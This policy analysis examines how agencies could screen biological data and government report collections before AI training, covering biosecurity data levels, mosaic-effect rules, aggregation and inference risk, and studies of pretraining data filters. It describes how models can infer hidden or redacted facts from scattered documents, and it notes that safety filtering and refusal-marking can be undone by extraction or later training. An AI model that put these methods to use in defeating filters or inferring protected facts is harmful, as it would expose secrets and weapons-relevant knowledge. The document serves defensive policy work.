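President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 addressed the release of federal data in section 4.7. Section 4.4(a)(ii)(B) called for a study of the national security implications of training generative AI models on biological data that the government hosts, generates, funds or owns, with recommendations for reducing the risks. The National Academies, a non-profit body that advises the government on science, carried out the study and published it after the order was revoked.

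In its chapter on data, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) is sceptical of restrictions. It argues that risky data are hard to define because nobody can reliably tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. Data that help a model recognise a dangerous virus may also help it confirm that a vaccine is harmless. Developers therefore can't pick out a few risky data points in advance, and their main option is to exclude large areas of biology. The report argues that this would be impractical, since the best models depend on very large amounts of general data, and would probably hinder research.

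It recommended that federal agencies fund public biological datasets suitable for AI, treat their databases as strategic assets, and keep good records of where the data came from. It also proposed that a national pilot programme for AI research look into central repositories for training data. Biden had asked about risk in his order, but these recommendations are mostly about supplying data. They would still help a screener somewhat, because an agency that knows where its data came from can trace the problems it finds.

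The committee's argument is strongest for the data it mainly considered, such as genetic sequences and protein structures. No expert can tell from a sequence what a model will learn from it in combination with a billion others. A report written in English is easier to judge, since a specialist can at least tell what it is about and whether it gives practical detail. Excluding reports is also likely to do less harm to a model's usefulness. Removing 500 reports from a million leaves a general science model with nearly all its training text, whereas removing a whole family of organisms from a biological model's training data may make the model useless for work on that family.

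That doesn't answer the committee completely, because removing some reports still leaves the inference risk from the ones that remain.

### Biosecurity data levels

A year later, in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) proposed restricting a small share of biological data. They sorted data into five biosecurity data levels by how much they expected each type to contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on it. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Levels 1 to 4 cover certain data about viruses, with the strictest controls on data most relevant to human pandemics.

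The controls increase with the level. At level 1, the data's host would manage access and keep logs. Users would have to prove their identity at level 2, get approval for their particular use at level 3, and be screened beforehand at level 4. For the top two levels, the group wants researchers to work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their programs on the data and take away only results that have passed a check. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would have to stay there.

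Bloomfield and colleagues would apply this only to newly created data. A new dataset can have conditions attached before its first release, unlike data that are already public. Good experimental data are also expensive and require expertise to produce, whereas computing power and code are increasingly easy to get. The group cites early evidence that biological models trained without certain data do worse on related tasks.

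Keeping the most dangerous data hard to obtain could also make open models less risky to release, because retraining their published weights takes data. This would matter for the Energy Department's open models, but only for abilities that depend on data nobody has released yet.

The proposal is partly a response to the failings of DURC review. Bloomfield and colleagues object that the DURC policies asked researchers and committees to apply vague standards such as "reasonably anticipated", and bound only institutions with government funding. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules for everyone, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. However, their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a model to learn something. They leave the hard part, turning that standard into precise technical categories,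 to the board.

More researchers support the general idea than support these particular levels. After a 2025 meeting marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call for safeguards on high-risk datasets (Iraola Iribarren, 2026, *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*). In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026), a smaller group argued for restricting a narrow set of pathogen data.

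### Objections from open science

Scientists share data partly so that others can check their work. According to the National Academies, NIH's push for open data since 2003 has arguably been as much about unreproducible results as about speeding up research. Restrictions would slow these checks. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves describe NIH committees that took months to decide who could use human genetic data. Some scientists found the decisions arbitrary and had little ability to appeal them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose deadlines and appeals, and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

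Secure environments also have drawbacks. In NIH's All of Us programme, which holds health and genetic data from volunteers, researchers can build a model inside the system but can't export it. The National Academies doubted that this was a suitable example for governing the biological data used to train AI. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that small laboratories would need public money for computing. A rule in one country also achieves little if laboratories elsewhere publish the same kind of data.

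Some advisers want policy to promote wider use of biological data. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, argues that such data are especially important for getting the benefits of AI. One bill before Congress in 2026 would make biological datasets ready for AI training. Agencies could prepare most data for wide use and restrict a small part, but the two aims compete for the same staff and money, and agencies may find it easier to measure how much data they have released than how well they have screened it.

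Nobody knows how narrow the restrictions can be and still work. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative treats as an open question whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model's abilities stay close to what its data describe, and acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models learn to generalise from less specific data. In that case the controls would burden legitimate researchers without stopping much misuse. It therefore seems sensible to test the levels on a few new datasets first, but not to publish everything in the meantime, because a dataset released by mistake can't be withdrawn.

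The proposal is of little use for screening old reports. Most of them are already public, and they are text, whereas the proposal's levels mainly describe laboratory measurements. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the concern wasn't off-the-shelf chatbots. An archive that an agency has never released is a harder case. The proposal doesn't cover its data because they are old, but the agency can still attach conditions before the first release, and the chance to do that is the main reason for restricting new data.

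### The four products under DURC review

A collection of biological reports doesn't need review for dual-use research of concern (DURC), because collecting documents isn't research with a biological agent. Past reviews of individual reports may still be useful. For a report written before 2012, a blank DURC entry means only that the policy didn't exist yet. For later federally funded work, a screener can ask the institution whether it assessed the project and whether it agreed to any limits on communicating the results. A limit on the original paper may be a good reason to keep related reports out of training.

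Generated questions and answers fit the old definition of DURC better than any other product, since they are new information and some could be misused, but they still do not meet it because no experiment produced them. A national laboratory should record its evaluation and could also ask its review committee to read the answers on sensitive subjects. Under the 2026 policy, these committees must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, so they are better qualified to do this than an export-control officer. They would need different instructions, though, because they usually judge what an experiment might do to an organism.

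If a later version of the biosecurity data levels covered text, the same questions and answers might count as newly created data even if every source report is old. Bloomfield and colleagues don't address this case. Their levels depend on what a model could learn from the data, and that would be a reasonable way to judge a set of generated answers.

The model weights are purely computational, and since July 2026 no DURC-type policy has encouraged laboratories to review them before release. The interagency group may not notice a worrying model until it is public. The Energy Department can still require such a review for its own projects, and it would not need a new law because it already controls when its models are released.

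The model's outputs come under review only if someone at a covered institution proposes laboratory work based on them. Elsewhere, the next check may be at the company that makes the synthetic DNA. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-science funds to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check customers and orders. The Congressional Research Service notes that suppliers and their customers, not necessarily AI model developers, are responsible for complying.

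## Reviewing a collection for what its documents reveal together

Apart from the rules on classification by compilation, one federal law, the OPEN Government Data Act, deals with aggregation risk in ordinary unclassified data. Congress passed it mainly to make agencies publish more of the data they hold.

### The risk in the OPEN Government Data Act

The OPEN Government Data Act became law in January 2019 as part of the Evidence Act. Each agency must keep an inventory of its data and publish what it can, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must give agencies criteria for deciding what to hold back. Under section 3511(a)(2)(E), in the U.S. Code's *Data inventory and Federal data catalogue*, the criteria must account for, among other things, the risk that information in a single data asset "in isolation does not pose a security risk" but does pose one when combined with other available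 information. A parallel clause covers privacy.

The wording covers inference risk as well as aggregation risk. It would apply to the pump in the running example, whose efficiency a reader can calculate from two individually harmless reports. It is also broad, because "other available information" includes material the agency never produced.

The duty is weaker than its wording suggests. Congress told OMB to write criteria for release decisions but didn't tell agencies to search what they had already released for dangerous combinations. The inventory also excludes data held on a national security system.

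OMB was slow to write the criteria. GAO found that it had missed the July 2019 deadline for the inventory guidance, which OMB did not issue until 15 January 2025. Until then, agencies worked from OMB's *Open Data Policy* (2013), which predated the Act but required agencies to consider the mosaic effect, taking other publicly available data into account, before releasing anything.

### The review ordered in 2023

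President Biden tried to go further in Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.7 repeats the Act's language on combined data almost word for word, then orders a two-step review.

The Chief Data Officers Council, which brings together the officials who manage data at each agency, had 270 days to develop initial guidelines for security reviews. It had to consult the Secretaries of Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. The guidelines had to cover federal data that could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own. They also had to preserve public access to government data.

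In the second step, agencies had 180 days after the guidelines were complete to review every data asset in their inventories. They then had to address the most serious CBRN risks of releasing those assets, including how someone could use the data to train AI systems.

This is probably the closest the government has come to ordering agencies to screen their public data for AI training, but the order had gaps. Although the guidelines had to cover cyberattacks, the steps agencies had to take afterwards concerned only CBRN weapons. Scanned reports may not count as data assets, so a reports collection could have fallen outside the review. The Act's definition of an agency also leaves out government-owned laboratories that contractors run. The Energy Department would still have had to list laboratory data under its own control, but it's unclear how much of the laboratories' material that would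 have included.

There is little public record of what happened next. The guidelines were due on 26 July 2024. That day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every 270-day action on schedule. Its main text describes many of these actions but not the guidelines. In October, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had finished all of the first year's tasks, more than a hundred, but it did not list the guidelines among its main achievements in safety and security. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked the order's requirements, last updated its findings in June 2024, before the guidelines were due.

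The best evidence comes from Kirsten Dalboe, who chaired the council. In *CDO Council 2024 Review* (Dalboe, 2024), she wrote on 30 December that the council had developed "initial AI Security Guidelines" and submitted them to OMB for further action. She doesn't mention section 4.7, but the council, the subject and the word "initial" all match that section, so these are very likely the guidelines Biden had ordered.

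President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If the 180 days ran from the July deadline, the agencies' reviews were due two days later, on 22 January. Some agencies may have been nearly finished, but it seems more likely that most had not started, because at the end of December Dalboe was still looking forward to the guidelines' next steps.

Neither the guidelines nor the results of any agency's review appear to be public. In mid-2026, the CDO Council's web page, *Chief Data Officers Council*, described working groups on open data, AI-ready data and data security but did not mention the guidelines. Some reviews may still have taken place, since an agency that found a dangerous dataset would have good reason not to disclose it. OMB could still publish the guidelines. Otherwise, an agency screening a collection in 2026 would have to repeat work that the council and five other parts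 of the government have presumably already done.

### What the 2025 guidance kept

OMB issued its long-delayed guidance, Young's memorandum M-25-05, five days before Trump revoked Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) confirmed that the memorandum was still in effect in February 2025. Agencies were still preparing to meet its requirements in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026).

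Young applies the term mosaic effect to any protected interest, such as privacy, national security or law enforcement. Before an agency discloses potentially sensitive information, it must consider other public data "in any medium and from any source". It then weighs the public interest in release against factors such as national security, information security, privacy, intellectual property and contracts. It does not have to publish data that would present a national security risk. If the factors are hard to weigh, "openness should prevail".

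The privacy instructions are much more detailed than the security ones. Agencies must reassess the risk that someone could identify people in anonymised data before each new release, because the risk changes over time. Young also refers them to statistical methods for reducing it. National security gets one short paragraph and a footnote telling data officers to work with classification officials, freedom of information officers and lawyers. That paragraph doesn't mention AI training. It also contains no instruction to reassess the risk as technology improves, although the argument for doing so is the same.

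Young does mention AI elsewhere, saying that agencies may consider data for release sooner if it is used to develop or test AI systems. This is sensible for weather records or road surveys. But section 4.7 would have combined wider release with a review of what a model might learn from the data. The surviving guidance encourages release without that review.

The memorandum could still help an agency screening a collection. It defines dissemination as the government-initiated distribution of information to any "non-government entity", which could be a single company. Handing a cleaned collection to an AI developer looks like dissemination under that definition, even if every report in it is already public, so an agency could reasonably consider the mosaic effect at that point. The memorandum's detailed list of factors is less helpful, because Young wrote it for data going into the public federal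 catalogue.

Agencies could also use the inventory to record whether anyone considered what the data reveal in combination. The required fields cover legal exemptions and restrictions on use, but not this. Agencies may add their own fields, so they would not have to wait for OMB.

Agencies may not have the staff for this kind of review. The guidance set nine deliverables, the last of them due by 30 September 2026, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Four weeks after that date, Ma (2026), in *State of the Evidence Act in 2026*, checked the 24 largest agencies. Only six had a current open data plan, which schedules an agency's decisions about releasing its data. Twelve of 72 senior data, evaluation and statistics posts were vacant. An agency without a current plan is unlikely to be checking what its documents reveal together.

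### Why neither problem has a general solution

Computer scientists have studied these risks since the 1970s. Statistical offices wanted to publish totals without exposing individuals, and the military wanted databases that people with different clearances could share. Researchers came to treat aggregation and inference as separate problems.

The computer scientist Teresa Lunt argued in *Aggregation and Inference* (1989) that people often mistook inference problems for aggregation problems. For example, a list of employees and a list of projects may both be harmless, while who works on which project is secret. The secret is the relationship between the lists, regardless of how much data they contain, and a database designer can protect that relationship directly. There are fewer true aggregation problems, such as the company phone list, where size and completeness make the collection sensitive.

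True aggregation is hard to control because there is no natural limit. If a company refuses to give out 500 phone numbers but will give out 50, a caller can ask ten times, or ten callers can ask once each. To prevent this, the company would have to remember what it had told each caller and know which callers were working together. Such tracking is difficult in a database with user accounts and impossible for public reports that anyone can download anonymously.

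Inferences are even harder to block, because a reviewer has to know which fact needs protection, and that may be impossible if nobody has worked it out yet. The reviewer also has to know what the reader already knows. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Cynthia Dwork gives the example of someone who knows that a particular woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out her height from a table of national averages, even if the table contains no data about her. Dwork proved more generally that any release useful enough to teach readers something can disclose a secret to a reader with the right outside knowledge.

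Logic would limit even a reviewer who knew both things. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every set of statements in ordinary mathematical logic, whether a given conclusion follows. Real reviews rarely run into that exact limit, because most useful inferences are probable, not certain. But someone must then decide how confident a reader has to be before a guess counts as a disclosure, which makes the reviewer's job less clear.

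### Counting the combinations

The simplest way to review a collection for combinations would be to compare every report with every other. A million reports form about 500 billion pairs. At one second per pair, comparing them all would take one computer about 15,800 years.

Ten thousand computers could check every pair of documents in about 19 months, which is very expensive but feasible. Checking every set of three is not feasible, because there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sets and the same computers would need more than 500,000 years. The inference in the secret peace talks example depended on three facts, and a real one might need a dozen.

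Nearly all these combinations are not worth checking, because reports on unrelated subjects, such as road paint and library fans, rarely reveal anything together. The two pump reports mattered because they described the same pump. If the agency's million reports fell into 50,000 groups of 20, with each group about one bridge, road or machine, there would be 190 pairs in each group and 9.5 million in all. One computer could check those pairs in about 110 days.

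Grouping works only if the reviewer knows how the reports are related. Two offices may have given the same pump different names, or the connection may be a supplier's batch number that nobody indexed. Sometimes there is no second report to group, because the reader supplies the missing fact from general knowledge.

A person looking for one particular fact also has a much easier task than the reviewer, who has to consider every fact that anyone might want.

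### Partial methods

The most practical approach is for the reviewer to start with the facts that need protection, as an attacker would. In the late 1980s Thomas Hinke proposed a version of this for databases that treats the data as a network and searches for indirect routes between two items whose direct connection is secret. For reports, specialists could list the sensitive facts, and software could find the documents most relevant to each. With 200 facts and 500 reports for each, a computer taking one minute per report would need about 70 days.

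This method finds only what the specialists thought to list. The list is likely to be more sensitive than anything in the collection, so an agency would need to write and store it on a suitably secure system. The Energy Department's classification office should do this work for nuclear weapons subjects, because even a reviewer's comment on public material can confirm classified information.

When a reviewer finds a troubling combination of documents, the agency may be able to remove just one of them. If a single maintenance report gives the power going into the pump, the agency can leave that report out of the training copy and keep the other document. This takes little work and loses little information. It fails if forty other reports repeat the figure, or if a developer gets the omitted report from a mirror site.

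Another approach is to control what each user sees over time. David Brewer and Michael Nash described a well-known version in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), based on the rules for financial consultants. A consultant may advise either of two rival banks, but after reading one bank's files can't open the other's. An agency could use similar rules for an unreleased archive on its own computers. Such rules are of little use for training, because a developer normally trains one model on the whole collection, including the documents the rules would keep apart.

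Statisticians often protect people's records by adding small random errors to published figures. Dwork's differential privacy makes this precise by limiting how much any one person's record can change the result. It works well for census tables, where nobody needs the exact answer for one household, but badly for technical reports. If each report were treated as one record in training, differential privacy would limit what a model learns from any one report but preserve the patterns that many reports support, and aggregation risk comes from those patterns. Adding errors to the reports themselves would also make their science unreliable. Young tells any agency that knowingly publishes altered data to explain how it altered the data and how uncertain the figures are.

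An agency could reasonably use the first two methods together. It would have specialists review the few subjects where combined documents could do serious harm, remove connecting documents where that would work, and leave the rest of the collection alone. For bridges, paint and pumps, this might mean almost no review, which seems right.

### Evidence that people can do this

Public documents can together contain knowledge that nobody has noticed, which Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called "undiscovered public knowledge". He found a harmless example in 1986. One set of medical articles reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Another reported that blood tends to flow less easily in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a painful narrowing of the blood vessels in the fingers. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested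 that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a small clinical trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

The best-known case involving weapons is the Nth Country Experiment, which the laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore ran from 1964 to 1967. The government wanted to know whether a country without secret information could design a nuclear weapon. The laboratory hired a few young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and had them work only from unclassified sources. Reviewers judged that they had produced a credible design on paper. The government classified the work and later released a heavily redacted summary.

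This is strong evidence that individually harmless documents can be dangerous together, at least for skilled and patient readers. It is weaker evidence about how much a collection contributes, because the physicists worked for years and relied on their training as much as on any set of reports. The laboratory also told them how their proposed tests would have turned out, which no library could have done. They built nothing, so the experiment didn't address the materials and industry a real programme needs. A model's uplift depends largely on how much of the physicists' skill and patience it could supply, which an experiment from the 1960s can't show.

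### Evidence that models can do this

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can infer a fact that is scattered across its training documents and stated in none of them. In one of five tasks, they gave Paris a code name and fine-tuned a model on statements of its distance from other cities, without ever identifying it as Paris. When asked to name the city without writing out any reasoning, the model could answer that it was Paris. It could also use this knowledge to answer other questions about the city.

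In another task, the researchers trained a model only on the results of individual coin tosses, and it could then report whether the coin was biased. In a third, they gave a model examples of the numerical inputs and outputs of an unknown function, and it could sometimes write the function's definition. GPT-4 generally did better than the older GPT-3.5. Models also tended to do better after training on the examples than when given them in the prompt.

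The ability was unreliable. Models failed on many of the more complex structures, and smaller models failed more often. The set-up also made inference easier, because the training data contained many clean, similarly worded clues to one hidden fact. A real collection is more likely to contain two or three clues in different formats, decades apart, among a million irrelevant documents. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a fact even when every explicit statement of it has been removed, but it doesn't show that this would usually happen.

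Later work found a sharper limit on models' ability to combine facts from separate documents. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as the name of a person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born. When asked where the person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer without written reasoning. They usually succeeded if they could write out the steps.

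This would have been more reassuring in 2023. By late 2026 the leading models routinely reason in writing before they answer, and many can search for documents as they go. A model with search tools doesn't need to have absorbed either pump report in training, because it can find both and divide one number by the other. (Training questions that join several documents are a separate concern, since they put the clues side by side.)

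Models are already good at inferring personal details. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) asked models to infer details such as location, age and income from the public comments of several hundred Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had models match anonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people. In the best case, the models found 68% of the matches, and 90% of their answers were correct. Older methods found almost none at that level of accuracy.

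Personal details are easy to infer because people mention the weather, their commute and their favourite shops without thinking about it. Engineering facts are more likely to require calculation and specialist knowledge, but models have improved greatly at both. Much of the protection for scattered facts has come from the labour of gathering them, and models have made that work much easier.

Apparently no one has published an experiment in which a model inferred a sensitive technical fact from a real government collection. This is weak evidence either way about whether models can do this, since anyone who succeeded would have good reason not to publish.

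### Klein's argument about redacted documents

The closest discussion of government records is Klein (2024), which presents an argument but no experiment. *AI and Declassification* warns that foreign intelligence services could use language models to guess the redacted text in declassified documents. Adam Klein, who used to chair the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism programmes, invited officials to read the article before publication because of its subject.

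Klein thinks models might detect small habits that human analysts would miss in how officials write about or redact certain programmes, and would also let a few analysts work through far more documents. Most of the models' guesses might be wrong, but analysts could discard those and follow up the rest. An adversary could improve the guesses by fine-tuning a model on stolen documents, earlier releases and its own assessments. Pairs of redacted and unredacted versions of the same document would be especially valuable, since the unredacted versions contain the right answers.

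The argument applies only partly to a public collection of technical reports. Readers of a redacted document can see from a black box that a secret exists, where it is and roughly how long it is, but an ordinary report on pumps has no such marks. A foreign intelligence service probably also has less stolen information to check its guesses against. But a reports collection is far larger than most declassified releases, and readers can combine its numbers by calculation, which is more reliable than guessing missing words.

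Klein's main proposal is that agencies test planned releases by having models try to infer the hidden text or work out secrets from many releases together. This would also work well for a collection that an agency plans to give to a developer. He admits that the test provides limited assurance, because the agency has to guess which models and data an adversary has, and next year's models may succeed where this year's failed. If the models fail to uncover anything, that result is useful evidence only for a short time, so the agency would need to repeat the test as models improve.

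Klein also considers releasing much less but rejects any drastic cut, arguing that the country should not accept the resulting loss of public trust. He is more open to changing how agencies redact new documents. They could replace each black box with a short description in brackets, as two Canadian oversight bodies already do, so that readers can no longer infer anything from the length of the missing text. Similarly, an agency that withholds a report from a collection could avoid leaving a visible gap.

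### Sensitive knowledge that no document contains

All these methods assume that the sensitive fact is already in the documents in some form, but models can also produce sensitive knowledge that is new. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

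Nothing suggests that government reports were the source. Cryptographers publish their work openly, and a model good enough at mathematics could presumably find such weaknesses using ordinary textbooks and papers. The case is therefore a poor argument for restricting any particular collection, because a reviewer who read every relevant document would have found no secret to remove.

It is a better argument for testing models as well as documents. Anthropic and OpenAI could choose whom to tell because they had not yet released the models when the weaknesses were found. A developer that finds a similar weakness after publishing a model's weights does not have that choice, because anyone with a copy can look for the same result.

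## Filtering documents by content and measuring the errors

Finding sensitive combinations takes specialists who know which facts need protection. Finding documents that are sensitive on their own is easier, and AI developers already do this with software that scores each document and removes the highest-scoring ones. This works fairly well on web text. A collection of government reports is smaller and more specialised, which makes the software's errors harder to measure and possibly more serious.

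### From word list to human reader

Developers usually filter in stages. A program first searches each document for words on a list. It can't distinguish a research paper from a news story that uses the same words, but it takes so little computing that developers can run it on everything, and it clears most documents at once. The rest go to a classifier, a fairly small model trained on labelled examples, which gives each document a score. The developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold or sends them to human reviewers. Web text contains far too many documents for people to read, so reviewers usually check a sample.

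*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of such a filter. Its word list cleared about 92% of documents. In a test on scientific papers labelled by experts, the list flagged 98% of the papers it was meant to find (its recall), but only 58% of the papers it flagged were correct (its precision). Precision fell to 44% when the researchers added web documents to the test. This balance is reasonable for a first stage because the classifier can clear harmless papers that the list flagged, but it never checks the papers that the list missed.

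Lowering a filter's threshold catches more documents of concern but also removes more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier scored documents between 0 and 1. Their filter removed 2% of the documents in the final stage of training with the threshold at 0.5, and 5% with it at about 0.01. Only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. The right threshold depends on how bad each error would be, so an agency shouldn't leave the choice to a developer's engineers.

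Filtering takes little computation, so the main expense is human reviewers' time. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computation that went into training, and processed roughly 550 billion tokens in about a day and a half on 80 processors. At that rate, the 20 billion tokens in the public works agency's million reports would take under two hours.

### Results for language models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for hazardous biology knowledge, after dropping questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25% on both versions.

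| Filter | Share removed, main stage and final stage | Stand-in questions, options shown | Stand-in questions, options hidden | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 8.4% and 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with a classifier added in the final stage | 8.4% and 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and they lost little or nothing in general ability. The higher average in the last row comes mostly from one reading test, so it isn't good evidence that filtering helps. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they acknowledged that this might affect the models in ways that standard tests don't show.

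The filtered models could still answer questions about a scientific paper when given its abstract. This matters a lot for a public collection, because a model with search tools can fetch an excluded report from the agency's own website. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool, so the model probably adds little. Their argument is less reassuring for a report that a beginner would struggle to find or understand. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models.

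*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, reports a smaller effect. The researchers removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch. Accuracy on a hazardous-knowledge test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut accuracy above chance by about a third. At the threshold they chose, the researchers found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary science. At stricter thresholds, performance fell most in ordinary chemistry and biology.

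Chen and colleagues also compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. On a test set of model-written documents, a large general model following written instructions did best, but it was too expensive to run on everything. They tried using it to recheck only the documents that a small classifier had flagged. This combined filter slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it, and the small classifier worked better alone. The researchers suspect that the test documents were too unlike real ones. An agency should therefore be wary of a vendor's accuracy figures unless the vendor measured them on documents much like the agency's own.

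Other developers have published less. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, it reused filters from the earlier GPT-4o and aimed them especially at hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study of the same models, adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. This is a crude measure because it removes ordinary biology at the same rate as hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that leading developers mentioned filtering without saying precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and left the detection of individual harms to future work.

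A filter can also remove part of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and varied the filter's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of the text. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing single words and phrases did less damage to knowledge of neighbouring biology than removing whole documents. In their largest model, filtering whole documents had the same effect on medical text as cutting training computation about thirtyfold, while filtering words and phrases was equivalent to a cut of more than 7,000-fold. This approach might suit old technical reports, since most mix routine material with occasional sensitive details, but the gaps would show a careful reader where those details were.

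*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes one of two other methods from July 2026 that avoid deleting anything. Developers mark hazardous sentences during training and teach the model to refuse questions about them. The resulting models kept 93% of their score on a broad knowledge test. However, the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights, and Chen and colleagues had objected to earlier methods of this kind because someone might extract it. That makes marking a poor choice for the open models the Energy Department plans to publish.

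In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead confined each kind of sensitive knowledge to a separate part of the model, which the developer can switch off. They tested the method on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. An agency could use one such model to serve both cleared laboratory staff and the public, without paying to train two. Anthropic, which took part in the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

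### Biological models trained without certain data

Developers of specialised biological models have mostly chosen to leave whole groups of organisms out of their training data. The data for two well-known open models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, omit many viruses. To test how well this works, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*).

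The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others. As the unfiltered models grew, they got better at predicting how a mutation would affect both kinds of protein. The filtered models got 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. But on a more basic test, one family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the largest filtered model's loss, so a good average result doesn't show that a filter worked for the organisms that most worry a reviewer.

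Developers can accurately exclude a whole group of organisms because databases already record which organism each protein came from, but doing so affects everyone who studies that group. *ViroBench* (Dong, 2026) found that for work on viral genomes, the variety of organisms in the training data mattered more than the size of the model. A public health laboratory therefore can't count on a larger model to make up for the excluded data. The proposed biosecurity data levels would restrict much less, but someone would first have to sort the data into levels.

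Later training can restore some of what filtering removed, from language models as well as biological ones.

### Software that predicts security markings

Agencies have a different kind of labelled example, the millions of documents that officials have already marked. Manual classification takes millions of hours of government work a year, according to Gelbard and Hamilton's *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2025), which is a strong reason to let software do some of it.

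Bass, Albanese and Zampieri (*DISC*, 2024) assembled 2,450 declassified documents on US policy towards three countries and trained five kinds of software to tell which had originally been classified. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. Gelbard and Hamilton used the same documents for a harder task, choosing among three levels, and the average F1 score fell to 0.75. Their best model found just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. That figure is uncertain because the collection has only 146 of them, but software that misses nearly 30% of documents at the highest level would be unacceptable if used alone.

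A program can also score well by picking up on leftover classification markings instead of sensitive content. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on leaked US diplomatic cables, many of which still had markings in the text. A simple program trained on the raw cables was 99.0% accurate, but the same kind of program was only 86.3% accurate after the markings were removed. The best of the six models tested on the cleaned cables reached 89.1%, and it still missed about 13% of the sensitive ones. Earlier studies of these cables generally don't say whether anyone removed the markings, so their scores may be inflated.

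Misspellings in old scanned reports are another source of error, because a word list won't recognise them. Bass and colleagues had a language model repair the scanned text. One result, which they presented as free of errors, says that the United States would sell replacement goods to Iran, but the garbled original appears to say Israel. A fluent but wrong sentence is harder to notice than a garbled one. A similar repair could change a number in an engineering report.

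Software that perfectly reproduces past classification markings could still pass documents that are unsafe for training. Officials classify documents for many reasons, such as protecting a negotiation, and a cable that would embarrass an ambassador may be of no use to someone planning serious harm. A dangerous report might be unclassified because it contains no government secret, or because its reviewer in 1962 saw nothing wrong with it. Software trained on these decisions learns to repeat them, including the mistakes.

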